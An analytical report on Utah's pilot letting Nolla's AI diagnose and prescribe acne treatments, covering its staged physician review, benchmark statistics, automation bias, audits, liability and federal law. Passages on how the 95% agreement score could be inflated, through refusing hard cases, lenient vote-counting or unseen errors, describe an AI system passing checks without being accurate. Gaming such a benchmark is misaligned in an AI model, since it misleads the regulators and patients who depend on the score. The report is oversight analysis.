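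Vaidya wrote that Utah's new pilots could eventually provide drugs "without human review". In stage 3, physicians still check a sample of at least 10% of prescriptions. If they check only that minimum, Vaidya's description will be accurate for about nine in ten patients, whose prescriptions no physician will ever look at unless someone reports a problem.

In the same FAQ, the Office writes that when a pilot includes diagnosis, a licensed clinician reviews the work "before it changes anyone's care". This is true of Nolla's pilot only in stage 1.

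### What 95 agreements in 100 cases can show

If physicians agree with the AI in exactly 95 of the first 100 cases, the agreement rate over a much larger number of patients could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%, at the standard 95% confidence level. In a second stage with 500 patients, physicians could dispute between about 10 and 55 prescriptions after the patients already have the drugs.

A target based on 100 cases will therefore pass some software that should fail. An AI that physicians would agree with 93% of the time in the long run has about a 29% chance of scoring 95 or better on 100 cases. An AI with a true rate of 97% has about an 8% chance of missing the target. With 500 cases, a score of 95% would narrow the range for the true rate to about 93% to 97%, a much better basis for a decision.

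If Nolla could check its score every day and apply as soon as it reached 95%, it would have many chances to pass by luck. The word "sustained" in the Office's rule may help prevent this, and a rule that fixed the number of cases in advance would prevent it.

How the reviewers' votes are combined could matter even more. If each of the two physicians agrees with the AI 97% of the time and their objections are unrelated, both agree in about 94% of cases, which is too low for the AI to pass. But if Nolla counts a case as an agreement whenever at least one physician approves, the score is 99.9%. Counting this way raised Doctronic's figure from 91% to 97%. Nolla's prescriptions need both approvals before they go out, so it would be natural to count a single objection as a disagreement.

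The hard-stop test allows no misses, but the AI could pass it and still miss some hard stops later because the test uses a limited sample. If the AI misses none in 100 relevant cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 such cases, the upper limit is 0.6%.

A healthy 25-year-old with a few pimples is not a relevant test of whether the AI stops pregnant women or people with severe acne. If only 10 of the first 100 patients should have triggered a hard stop, and the AI stopped all 10, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. Nolla can use invented questionnaires to further test rules that depend on the patient's answers, but to test the severity limit it would need a large set of real faces with severe acne.

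### Is 95% the right number?

The Office does not explain how it chose 95%. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, raised the general problem at a conference. He asked whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. "We don't know the answer to these questions," he said.

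A 95% target is easier to defend for a mild acne cream than for sepsis. But Utah requires Legion Health, whose AI has the easier job of only renewing psychiatric drugs, to exceed 98% before it moves on. There are two decent reasons for Nolla's lower target: psychiatric drugs can do more harm, and two good dermatologists may well choose different creams for the same face, so no software could match both of them 98% of the time.

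Nolla could test the second reason without extra reviews. Two physicians already review each of the first cases, so it could report how often they agree with each other. Without that rate, the AI's 95% agreement with physicians is difficult to interpret. It would be very good if the physicians agree with each other in 93% of cases, but poor if they agree in 99%.

### Why agreement is not the same as being right

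Concordance measures whether a physician accepts the AI's decision. It would measure correctness only if the physicians were always right and formed their opinions independently of the AI.

The short list of drugs makes agreement easy. If a program prescribed azelaic acid to every adult with mild acne it accepted, a physician asked only whether the prescription was acceptable would usually approve, because azelaic acid is a reasonable treatment for most of these people. The program might come close to 95% agreement without using any photographs. It would score much lower if the physician had to write down a choice of drug first.

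The rule for stage 1 also covers only the prescriptions that the AI writes. If it turns someone away or hands them to a clinician, the two physicians have no prescription to approve. A company could raise its score by making the software refuse more of the difficult cases. That isn't bad for safety, and the Office wants companies to treat a handover as the tool working correctly. It writes that agreements leave a company with nothing to gain "by escalating less". This is probably true in stage 1, because the physicians may disagree with the AI's prescription if it keeps a doubtful case. The incentive to hand over such cases is weaker in stage 3, when physicians see few of them and the company still needs a clinician for each handover.

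The score also counts all disagreements equally, whether the reviewer would have preferred a weaker tretinoin or recognizes a skin cancer the AI missed. Unless the protocol makes exceptions for serious errors, an AI could miss five cancers in 100 cases and still pass. Doctronic graded its disagreements by medical risk, and Nolla should do the same.

### Automation bias

Reviewers may also agree with the AI because they have seen its answer. This tendency to accept a computer's suggestion with too little scrutiny is called automation bias, and several experiments have found it in clinicians, including experienced ones.

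In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

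In a larger experiment published in *JAMA* the same year, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians diagnosed 73% correctly. An ordinary AI model raised this by about 3 percentage points, while a deliberately biased one lowered it by about 11. Showing the clinicians which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on did not reliably protect them from its errors.

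Training may not be enough either. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI worked through six written cases. Those who received error-free advice from a chatbot scored about 85%, while those whose advice contained errors in three of the six cases scored about 73%.

None of these experiments involved acne, and judging whether a cream is suitable is easier than reading a mammogram. The researchers also planted far more errors than Nolla's reviewers should expect to see. Rarer errors could be easier to miss, because people tend to pay less attention when a machine is almost always right.

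Automation bias would make the 95% target easier to meet, because errors that reviewers miss are counted as agreements. Suppose the AI is wrong in 10 of 100 cases and a single reviewer notices half of the errors. The measured agreement is 95%, so software with a 10% error rate passes. If a second physician also notices half, independently of the first, the two together catch 7 or 8 of the 10 errors on average, which lowers the score to 92% or 93%, and the AI fails. This is a strong argument for having two reviewers, but it is weaker if both see the same suggestion on the same screen, because they are then likely to miss the same errors.

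Reviewers may also have a legal reason to agree with the AI. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a Brown University study in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. The share who sided with the patient who sued was 56.3% when the story involved no AI and 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed. A physician who knows this could reasonably worry that wrongly overriding the AI is riskier than wrongly agreeing with it.

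The simplest remedy is for physicians to review the photographs and answers and record a diagnosis and treatment before seeing what the AI chose. This takes a few more minutes per case, which is manageable for 100 patients. It may also protect the reviewers. In a second study that Nonalgorithmic describes, about 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who read a scan only after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand.

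Nolla could also mix in cases with a known mistake, such as a tretinoin recommendation for a face with rosacea. If the reviewers approve these, their agreement on the real patients means little. The Office's FAQ does not require either method.

### What physicians can catch after the fact

From stage 2 on, a review can no longer prevent a bad prescription, only shorten the time a patient uses it. With weekly reviews, a patient might apply the wrong cream for up to a week before a physician sees the case. With monthly samples, it could be a month, and a physician might never see a case that isn't sampled.

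Sampling catches common errors more reliably than rare ones. If 5 of 1,000 prescriptions are wrong, a random 10% sample misses all five about 59% of the time. If 50 are wrong, it misses all of them less than 1% of the time. Stage 3 is therefore a good way to notice that the AI has started repeating an error, for instance after a software update, but a poor way to find the few patients it has seriously misjudged.

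The second safeguard in stage 3, the full review of reported problems, is supposed to find those patients, but it depends on people noticing the harm. Someone with a burning face will probably complain, but someone who is treating a skin cancer with acne cream may not realize there is anything to report. A "clinical disagreement" likewise requires a clinician who has seen the case.

The Office also doesn't specify how to choose the sample. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate. A sample weighted toward risky cases, such as patients with acne just below the severity limit or patients over 50, would find more errors from the same number of reviews. Half of the sample could be random and half targeted. Nolla should not make the choice alone, since it could easily fill its quota with straightforward cases.

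The Office seems to doubt that such checks amount to real review. On 24 November 2026, working with state representative Dave Shallenberger, it posted a draft law on clinical AI for the 2027 legislative session. Nonalgorithmic reports that under the draft, "meaningful review" requires a licensed provider to evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient, and to have the power to change or reject it. Checking a sample or checking afterwards would not count, nor would review by a clinician with too many cases, too little time or too little information.

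By that definition, Nolla's patients get meaningful review only in stage 1, and only if the two physicians have enough time and information to judge each case. Stages 2 and 3 would still be legal, because the draft allows AI to act before a clinician's review, or without meaningful review, under a regulatory mitigation agreement like Nolla's. Once that agreement and any extensions ran out, Nolla could not keep running stage 3 as an ordinary business. The draft does not yet have a bill number, and the Office calls the text "not set in stone".

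### The case for looser review

The mildness of the drugs is a good answer to many of these doubts about Utah's approach. A 5% disagreement rate among 500 patients would produce 25 disputed prescriptions, most of which would probably involve a cream that is too strong, too weak or second best. A week or two of dry skin is tolerable in a test of whether the AI can work alone, provided that patients know they are taking part, but the same disagreement rate would be unacceptable for blood thinners.

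Permanent prior review would also keep the AI from treating more people than the available physicians can check, even if it saved them some time. The pilot is supposed to find out whether that limit is necessary for mild acne, and it can't do so unless the AI at some point acts before a physician reviews the case.

Patients can also ask for a free consultation with a physician at any hour. For side effects, this is better access than most dermatology patients have, since few clinics answer calls on a Sunday night. It is less likely to catch a wrong diagnosis, because a patient who trusts the app has no reason to call.

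The Office also stresses that missing a benchmark stops a company's advance and does not extend the timeline. The company has to stay in stage 1 and keep paying two physicians per case while its twelve months run out. This gives Nolla a strong reason to get its software right early, but also a reason to hope for lenient reviewers.

However, the benchmark applies only to entering stage 2. A serious adverse event sends the whole pilot back to full review, but the Office's list of triggers does not include a fall in agreement. If physicians agreed with only 90% of prescriptions during stage 2, nothing in the FAQ would automatically restore prior approval. The Office could threaten to end its contract with Nolla, and it probably would not let Nolla advance further. An automatic return to stage 1 whenever physician agreement fell below 95% over, say, 100 consecutive cases would be simpler and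 would not depend on the Office's willingness to act.

The first stage is cautious for drugs this mild, and more cautious than ordinary telehealth. The weak point is the decision to move on to the second stage. The Office could make that decision much stronger by requiring blind reviews and a fixed number of cases, neither of which would delay the pilot much.

### The stage reached by December 2026

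As of 5 December 2026, two months into the pilot, neither Nolla nor the Office had announced a move to stage 2 or published results. The pilot was therefore most likely still in stage 1, with two physicians approving each prescription. The number of patients treated was not public either.

Doctronic's experience suggests that the first stage can last a long time. Tanner reported on 4 November that a licensed practitioner was still authorizing every Doctronic renewal, about ten months after patients began using the service. Nolla could move faster because it needs fewer patients to finish its first stage, and all of them have the same condition. If it doesn't, most of the pilot's year will pass before the AI prescribes anything on its own.

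## Reporting, audits and liability

Once physicians stop approving each prescription in advance, Utah will depend largely on Nolla's own reports to learn how the patients are doing. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy writes in its FAQ that companies in care pathway pilots file monthly safety summaries and quarterly operational reports. These track how often physicians agree with the AI, which hard stops it triggered, how often it escalated a case and what users complained about. The Office's general guide to the sandbox, *Regulatory Relief Process*, gives a fuller calendar for health-care companies:

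| Report | Main contents | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | Product performance, safety figures, adverse events | The Office |
| Quarterly | Less frequent data, trends, lessons learned | The Office |
| Quarterly public report | Current stage, dates and results behind each move to a new stage, disagreements between AI and physicians | Everyone |
| Annual, by the end of month 11 | Overall safety, measured health benefits, obstacles, any request for an extension or a new law | The Office |

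The Office and the company also meet every month to go through the data and discuss whether the agreement needs changes.

Nolla had published no results by 5 December 2026, but its first quarterly reports should not be due until early January 2027, three months after the launch. The Office "expects" companies in general to release a public report, but Nolla is required to do so only if its agreement includes that term.

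In that report, a company should compare the AI's disagreement rate with a measured rate at which human reviewers disagree with each other. Readers need the human rate to interpret Nolla's 95% target. But the Office's minimum contents do not include the number of patients or adverse events, so a company could meet the requirements without telling the public whether its product had hurt anyone.

People who want more information can file a request under Utah's public records law, though the Office may withhold trade secrets. The annual report to the Legislature is also public, but the one due in November 2026 could cover at most the pilot's first eight weeks. When lawmakers take up the draft bill on clinical AI in early 2027, they will probably have one quarterly report on Nolla to consult.

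The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Doctronic also requires a final report on harm to users, complaints and lawsuits within 30 days of the pilot's end. The general reporting calendar does not require a final report. Under that calendar alone, Nolla would not have to report on the last month of its pilot or on injuries that patients discover after the pilot ends.

### The 24-hour rule

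Nolla must tell state regulators within 24 hours about any critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event. According to the Office, this immediately pauses the "autonomous pathways", and physicians go back to reviewing every case. No one has to establish that the software was at fault before the pause begins.

In stage 1 the pause changes little, because physicians already approve every prescription. In stage 2, returning to full review presumably means that physicians again check each prescription before it goes out. The Office does not specify in its FAQ whether this review requires one physician or two, who may lift the pause, or what Nolla has to prove first.

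The pause stops new prescriptions, but some patients will have received a cream in the days before it without a physician looking at their case. If a faulty software update caused the event, those patients are at the greatest risk, and the physicians should start with them.

The FAQ does not define "severe", so it is unclear which events count. In drug trials, the FDA counts an event as "serious" if it involves death, a threat to life, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect, among other things. By that standard, a skin burn that the patient treats at home would usually not count. It is also unclear whether the 24 hours run from the event or from when Nolla learns of it. For a hospital stay, the difference could be weeks, because a hospital has little reason to notify Nolla.

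The automatic pause also gives Nolla a reason to call a borderline event moderate, because each pause requires it to pay physicians to approve every case again. A fixed list of reportable events, such as any emergency room visit, would leave less room for judgment.

The 2024 Act required participants to report certain incidents to the Office "immediately", according to a section reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Utah Statutes*. The current chapter has no such section, so the duty now has to come from the agreement and the Office's own rules.

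A gradual fall in physicians' agreement with the AI does not trigger the rule, but Nolla's proposal may cover it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy asks applicants for a "protocol for phase rollback" to follow if performance indicators worsen, according to its rubric for short proposals, *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*. Any such protocol in Nolla's final proposal is binding.

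### How the state checks the figures

Section 13-72-401 of the Utah Legislature's Act requires the Office to conduct "regular audits" of Nolla's AI while its agreement is in effect, but sets no interval. The Office promises to verify the key figures "rather than accepting them". It also plans for technical auditing firms and academic health organizations to review de-identified decision logs and try to break the software's guardrails.

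Outside checks would be an improvement on the early months of Doctronic's pilot, when the company graded its own cases.

A decision log records what the software received, which rules it applied and what it did. With a complete log, an auditor can recalculate the agreement rate and confirm that every "yes" to the pregnancy question led to a stop. But Nolla supplies the log, so the auditor also needs a way to detect missing cases. The auditor could compare the log with the prescriptions that pharmacies received, or send invented patients through the app and check whether they appear in the log.

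The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Nolla requires individual-level data to be de-identified before outside validation. This creates a problem specific to this pilot, because Nolla's software makes its diagnosis from a scan of the face, and federal privacy rules list full-face photographs among the details that identify a person. If the auditors get the log without the pictures, they can check whether a severity score of 2.4 led to a permitted cream, but not whether the patient had rosacea.

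Nolla could get around this by cropping the photographs to patches of cheek or chin, but a reviewer would then not see the pattern across the whole face, which helps distinguish acne from rosacea. It could also ask some patients for permission to show their full photographs to an outside dermatologist, since the agreement allows disclosure to someone the patient has specifically chosen. Full photographs from a few hundred consenting patients would allow a far better audit than thousands of rows of scores.

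### Patient data and advertising

Nolla may not "sell, lease, license, or otherwise transfer" user data, health information or metadata derived from them to any third party. The agreement makes five exceptions:

- companies that host the data or provide technical services on Nolla's behalf
- Utah pharmacists, pharmacies and treating providers, as far as they need the data to fill a prescription or provide care
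- the Office, the Division and auditors the Office has vetted
- disclosures required by law, a court order or a subpoena
- third parties the patient has specifically designated, with explicit consent

These are narrow enough to exclude an advertising network unless a patient names it, so Nolla could not tell a network that someone has acne in order to show them ads elsewhere.

The data clauses cover only transfers, however, and do not stop Nolla from using the data. Unlike Doctronic's contract, Nolla's does not ban commercial use. Unless Nolla's proposal adds a ban, the company could train its next model on images of Utah patients' faces and later sell access to that model. Whether such a model counts as "derived metadata" is debatable.

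Nolla must label advertisements in the app and disclose its business ties. This rule closely follows Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots and keeps that law's term "supplier", which appears nowhere else in these clauses. The chatbot law also generally bars companies from choosing advertisements based on what a user has typed. Nolla's data clauses contain no such restriction, so the company could show a moisturizer advertisement to someone who has just reported dry skin from tretinoin. The advertisement might be useful, but a patient may have trouble telling it from medical advice when both come from the app that wrote the prescription.

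### Whose name is on the prescription

Because the AI has no license, a human physician is the prescriber of record even for orders that no physician has seen. The Office says in its answers on refills that a physician approves each order "either directly or through the protocol" that physicians set for the AI. Under the protocol, the physician approves a rule in advance and the software applies it. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, rejects this arrangement, arguing that software is not a licensed professional and should not refill prescriptions on its own. The Office's reasoning is even harder to apply to first prescriptions, because a protocol can specify what to prescribe for moderate acne, but an image model still has to determine whether the patient has it.

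### Insurance and the right to sue

Before enrolling its first patient, Nolla had to either obtain malpractice insurance that explicitly covers "AI-initiated clinical risks" or insure itself. An ordinary policy covers the work of clinicians, so an insurer might refuse to pay for a decision that no clinician made. Doctronic bought a policy that covers its AI, according to Fortune (2026). Press reports on Nolla's launch did not mention which option Nolla chose.

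A company that self-insures pays claims out of its own money. A hospital chain with large reserves can do this, but Nolla is a startup whose last announced funding was $4.5 million, and a claim over a single missed melanoma could use up much of that. The Office gives no minimum for coverage or reserves in its FAQ. Many malpractice policies cover only claims that arrive while the policy is in force. Under such a policy, a patient who learns in 2028 that a lesion treated as acne was cancer could collect from the insurer only if Nolla had kept up its coverage or bought an extension.

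The agreement's ban on disclaiming liability in Nolla's terms of service is stricter than the Office's FAQ, which bars companies only from "broadly" disclaiming it. The ban does not mention purely financial losses or arbitration. Arbitration leaves a company liable but moves the dispute from a court to a private arbitrator. Nolla had to submit its terms to the Office before the launch, so the Office had a chance to object to any terms that disclaimed liability for financial losses or required arbitration.

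The agreement also preserves the right of anyone who is "physically harmed" to seek a legal remedy from Nolla. Doctronic's contract uses the broader term "harmed". A Nolla patient whose photographs leaked would have to rely on the general clause that keeps all other laws in force, which is probably enough.

The Division is the exception because it has agreed to limits on its own enforcement. It might therefore be unable to act on a prescription even if the patient can sue over it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes the same arrangement in its summary of Legion's agreement, under which the state waives certain licensing enforcement but not liability to patients.

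For most patients, the right to sue will have little practical value. A malpractice case needs expert witnesses, who can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and few lawyers would take one over an injury as minor as three weeks of sore skin. It is more realistic for patients to file a complaint. The Office takes general concerns about a pilot, the Division handles complaints about licensed practitioners, and the Division of Consumer Protection handles complaints about deceptive business practices.

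### An invented case from stage 2

Carla, the software error and the dates in this example are all invented.

Carla is 38 and has ulcerative colitis, which has been inactive for years. She reports it in Nolla's questionnaire. A recent update has broken the rule that should block clindamycin for people with that disease, and on a Monday the software sends her pharmacy an order for a clindamycin gel. The pharmacy's records show that she takes mesalamine, a drug used mainly for ulcerative colitis, but the pharmacist fills the order. That Sunday, the day before a physician is due to review her case, she goes to the hospital with bloody diarrhea and stays for four days.

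Once Nolla learns of the hospital stay, it should report the stay within 24 hours and return to full physician review. If Carla sues, she first has to prove that the gel made her ill. That may be hard, because little clindamycin passes through the skin and colitis can flare up without an identifiable cause. A positive test for *C. difficile*, the bacterium that causes most severe cases of antibiotic colitis, would help her, and without one she might lose against every defendant.

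The patient's best claim against Nolla is ordinary negligence, because Nolla released an update without checking that it still stopped patients like her. The log would show her answer next to the prescription, which Nolla would find hard to explain. She might also argue that Nolla practiced medicine without a license, since violating a safety law can count as evidence of negligence. Nolla would reply that Utah had permitted it, and the agreement preserves patients' remedies "except as related to the relief granted".

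It is unclear whether a court would hold Nolla to the standard of a doctor. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello of Stanford said of Doctronic that courts had not worked this out, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". Nolla might want a court to treat it as a health-care provider, which Utah's malpractice law defines broadly, because the state caps damages for pain and suffering in malpractice cases at $450,000.

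Carla could also argue that the software is a defective product, and then she might not have to prove carelessness. American courts have often been reluctant to treat software as a product, but in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims go ahead against the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI.

The physician named as prescriber of record did not see Carla's answers before she fell ill, and the pilot's design did not require it. To hold the physician liable, Carla would have to show that a careful physician in that role would have acted differently, such as by insisting on tests after every update. No court has defined what the role requires, or whether being named on a prescription creates a duty to a patient the physician has never heard of. If the weekly review had been on Wednesday and the physician had missed her answer, the claim would look much more like ordinary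 malpractice.

Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* asks how a pharmacist's own responsibility for a prescription applies when an AI made the decision. In *Schaerrer v. Stewart's Plaza Pharmacy* (2003), the Utah Supreme Court refused to hold pharmacists strictly liable for a drug they had dispensed as prescribed, partly because a physician who knows the patient weighs the risks. In *Downing v. Hyland Pharmacy* (2008), the court allowed a negligence claim against a pharmacy accused of dispensing a diet drug after it had been withdrawn from the market.

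No physician had evaluated Carla's case. Her lawyer could argue that the pharmacist should have called Nolla's physician, because the pharmacist knew that the order came from an AI and could see the mesalamine. The pharmacy would answer that it received a valid order under a licensed doctor's name.

The division of blame would matter to Carla because in Utah each defendant generally pays only its own share of the fault. If a jury assigned 60% of the fault to Nolla and Nolla could not pay, she could not collect that 60% from the physician or the pharmacy.

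### Whether a physician can answer for an unseen case

Doctors already take responsibility for some patients they never meet. Under a standing order, a physician signs a rule and nurses vaccinate everyone who fits it. Supervising physicians may also check only some of an assistant's charts. These physicians choose the role and are paid for it, and patients have a specific person to hold accountable. A physician whose name is on the prescriptions also has a good reason to make sure the company tests its software.

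In those arrangements, however, a licensed human applies the rule, can stop when something looks wrong, and answers for their own mistakes. When software applies the rule, the physician is the only person whose license is on the order. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions in stage 3, 10 of them wrong, and a physician checks a random 10%. On average, nine of the ten wrong prescriptions would carry the name of a physician who never saw them.

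In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely control. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The American Medical Association's policy places liability for the failures of autonomous clinical AI on its developers, who are in the best position to manage the risk.

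In its 2024 guidance, the Federation of State Medical Boards held the doctor more responsible, reasoning that a doctor who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. That is fair in stage 1, but in stage 2 the doctor has no recommendation to respond to until the patient already has the drug.

Legal scholars have disagreed mostly about how much liability the company should bear. Frank Pasquale argued in 2020 that when AI replaces a physician instead of assisting one, its maker should be strictly liable, so an injured patient would not have to prove carelessness. Ryan Abbott argued in 2018 that once a machine is safer than a person, courts should judge its errors by the more lenient standard of negligence, because stricter rules would discourage companies from automating dangerous work. The law generally protects physicians who follow the standard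 of care, as Sara Gerke, Nicholson Price and Glenn Cohen pointed out in 2019, but no such standard exists yet for a prescriber of record who sees no patients.

The fairest split is probably for Nolla to answer for individual errors by its software, and for physicians to answer for what they control. They can refuse a bad protocol, demand tests and act on warning signs in the reviews. A physician who did all that should not pay for Carla's hospital stay. According to a commentator in Drug Topics (2026), Doctronic has acknowledged that both the company and its physicians are liable for problems with its AI. That is good for patients, but it does not settle how much each would pay, so Nolla's physicians should make sure the company's insurance also covers them.

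The disciplinary terms in the Office's contract with Doctronic protect a named prescriber only if they have no direct contact with patients. This gives physicians the wrong incentive, because one who phones a patient to check on a strange case could lose the protection. If Nolla's Schedule A copies that condition, its physicians will be safest from discipline when they don't contact the patients whose prescriptions carry their names.

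## What federal law says about AI that prescribes

Any promise by Utah not to discipline these physicians binds only Utah. A valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, and a state agency cannot waive it by contract. In its FAQ, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy limits its agreements to Utah's own rules. However, its agreement with Doctronic preserves all laws "not expressly waived or modified", which wrongly suggests that the Office could waive a federal law.

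Two parts of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act matter most for Nolla. One limits who may order a prescription drug, and the other limits which medical software a company may sell without the FDA's permission. Nolla could comply with one and still violate the other.

### Who may order a prescription drug

The federal rule on prescribing is in section 353(b) of Title 21 of the U.S. Code, under *Exemptions and consideration for certain drugs, devices, and biological products*. It covers drugs that are unsafe to use without the supervision of "a practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". A pharmacy may dispense these drugs only on that practitioner's written prescription, on an oral one that the pharmacist promptly writes down, or as a refill that the prescriber has authorized.

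If a pharmacy dispenses the drug in any other way, the drug counts as "misbranded", a term otherwise used mostly for drugs with bad labels. The pharmacy is the first to break the law, but the Act also prohibits causing a violation, so Nolla and its physicians could also be liable. A first offense is a misdemeanor, and prosecutors do not have to prove intent. Prison is unlikely in a case over azelaic acid, but a pharmacy chain's lawyers could see the notice that an AI issued a prescription and tell the pharmacists not to fill it.

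States decide which professions count as "licensed by law" under Section 353(b), because the section doesn't list them. That is why a nurse practitioner's prescription is valid. Utah's best argument is that if a state can license nurse practitioners to prescribe, perhaps it can license software too.

However, Utah has not licensed any software. The Office writes in its FAQ that an agreement "does not license AI companies to practice a regulated profession". In Doctronic's case, the Division only promised not to take action over unlicensed practice, which would be unnecessary if the practice were licensed. Nolla's software therefore cannot be the practitioner that federal law requires, so the prescription has to come from the physician whose name is on it.

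An older provision in the same section exempts drugs that a pharmacy dispenses on prescription from many labeling rules, but the exemption does not cover a business that dispenses drugs "pursuant to diagnosis by mail". An app that diagnoses acne from uploaded photographs looks like a modern version of that. However, telehealth companies have worked this way for years, so the phrase is unlikely to stop Nolla.

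### A physician's name on an unseen case

Stage 1 of the pilot easily satisfies the prescribing rule. Two licensed physicians review each case and approve the order, so the order is theirs even though software drafted it.

In stage 2, a prescription goes out under a physician's name before that physician knows about the patient. To defend this, Nolla would need an argument like the Office's on refills, that a physician approves an order by setting the protocol.

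Standing orders are a precedent for dispensing prescription drugs to people the prescribing physician has never met. Before naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, became available without a prescription in 2023, many states had a physician sign an order that let pharmacists dispense it this way. But naloxone, unlike an acne cream, required no diagnosis of the buyer.

Cases about online pharmacies are less favorable to Nolla. In *United States v. Smith* (2009), a business had customers fill in a web form, and its doctor approved their orders without speaking to them. The federal appeals court interpreted "prescription" in section 353(b) to mean an order that follows some kind of examination or consultation by a licensed doctor.

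A judge could distinguish Nolla's pilot from that business, which sold addictive painkillers, because Nolla's drugs are mild and its physicians are supposed to review each stage 2 case within a week. But the doctor in *Smith* approved the orders before they went out. Nolla's arrangement looks legally doubtful from stage 2 onward, especially in stage 3, when no physician will ever see most cases.

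Sara Gerke reads the law more strictly. In a University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign news release on her research, she said that the "plain text interpretation" requires a licensed human physician and that Utah's refill pilot "might be a violation". She was discussing Doctronic, whose patients already have a clinician's order for the drug. Nolla's legal position is weaker because its patients have no earlier order.

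### The Healthy Technology Act

Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced the U.S. Congress' *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), or H.R. 238, on 7 January 2025. The bill would change the definition of a practitioner under section 353(b) to include AI that meets two conditions.

The bill H.R. 238 would require an AI to have authorization "pursuant to a statute of the State involved" before it could prescribe a drug, according to the text quoted in the Office of Rep. Schweikert's *Congressman introduces bill that would allow AI to replace your doctor* (2025). The AI would also need the FDA's approval, clearance or authorization. PolicySoup's *H.R. 238 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the permitted routes, which include the ordinary ones for medical devices and the one for emergencies.

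Nolla might meet the state condition. No Utah statute expressly allows software to prescribe tretinoin, but the sandbox law lets the Office permit uses of AI that another law would block, and an agreement under that law is arguably authorization "pursuant to" a statute. The FDA condition is harder to meet. Even if the bill passed, it would not help Nolla until the FDA had authorized the software.

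The bill was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in late July 2026. If it does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire and a member would have to reintroduce it.

Bressman takes the bill as a sign that the law is "at minimum, unsettled" until Congress acts. That is fair, but the bill is weak evidence by itself. Its stated purpose, in its official title, is to "clarify" the law, so a supporter could argue that AI can already qualify. Courts also give little weight to bills that never passed when interpreting older statutes.

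### Whether the app is a medical device

Under the Act, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disease. In 2016, Congress exempted some programs that help clinicians make decisions. The FDA's current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains the exemption. A program must meet all four of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
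2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health-care professional or gives them recommendations.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not primarily rely on the software.

Nolla's face scan appears to fail the first condition. The FDA counts photographs taken for a medical purpose as medical images and gives dermatology as an example. It also counts pictures taken for another reason if software later analyzes them for a medical purpose, so using an ordinary phone camera makes no difference.

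The guidance also describes programs that remain devices. One maps a picture of a skin lesion to determine whether it is malignant. Another highlights abnormalities in an image and assesses how severe the disease is, much like Nolla's acne severity score.

Removing the scan would not be enough to keep the software from being a device. According to the FDA, software that gives recommendations to patients instead of professionals is a device. In stage 1, Nolla could argue that its software advises the two reviewing physicians. From stage 2 onward, the software sends an order to the pharmacy without prior review by a professional, so it also fails the third and fourth conditions.

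The case for considering Nolla's system a device is stronger than the case for Doctronic's. Doctronic has a better claim to the exemption on images, because its software photographs pill bottles, not patients' bodies. Even so, Gerke, Ravi Parikh of Emory University and Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School concluded in a 2026 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that Doctronic's system "should probably be considered a device".

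The guidance does not bind anyone, and since 2024 courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. Nolla would still have a weak argument if it claimed that a selfie is not a "medical image", because the restriction on medical images is in the statute itself and the app takes the pictures to diagnose acne.

### What the 2026 guidance relaxed

On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software with a more lenient version, and it made a minor correction later that month. Critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, had said that it imposed limits with no clear basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

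Under the new version, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a clinician a single recommendation instead of a list of options, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

This does not help Nolla much. The guidance pairs its examples of tolerated software with similar programs that the FDA would still regulate. For instance, a program may draft a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment if a professional reviews and finalizes the plan. If the program also analyzes brain scans, the FDA would still regulate it. The FDA loosened its rules for software that advises doctors, but not for software that reads medical images.

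The pilot could be legal even if the app counts as a medical device. The FDA exempts many low-risk devices from review before sale and chooses not to enforce its rules against some others. Nolla might argue that its acne app belongs in one of these groups. Whether it would qualify is far from certain, because the app also decides who gets a prescription drug and could mistake a skin cancer for a pimple.

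### What the FDA has said about Utah

The FDA has said very little. In July 2026, a spokesperson told the Associated Press, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that the agency had not authorized any AI chatbots. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought permission. Oskowitz, the co-founder, said the company tries "not to get too deep into the weeds" on regulation, even though its product depends on a regulatory waiver.

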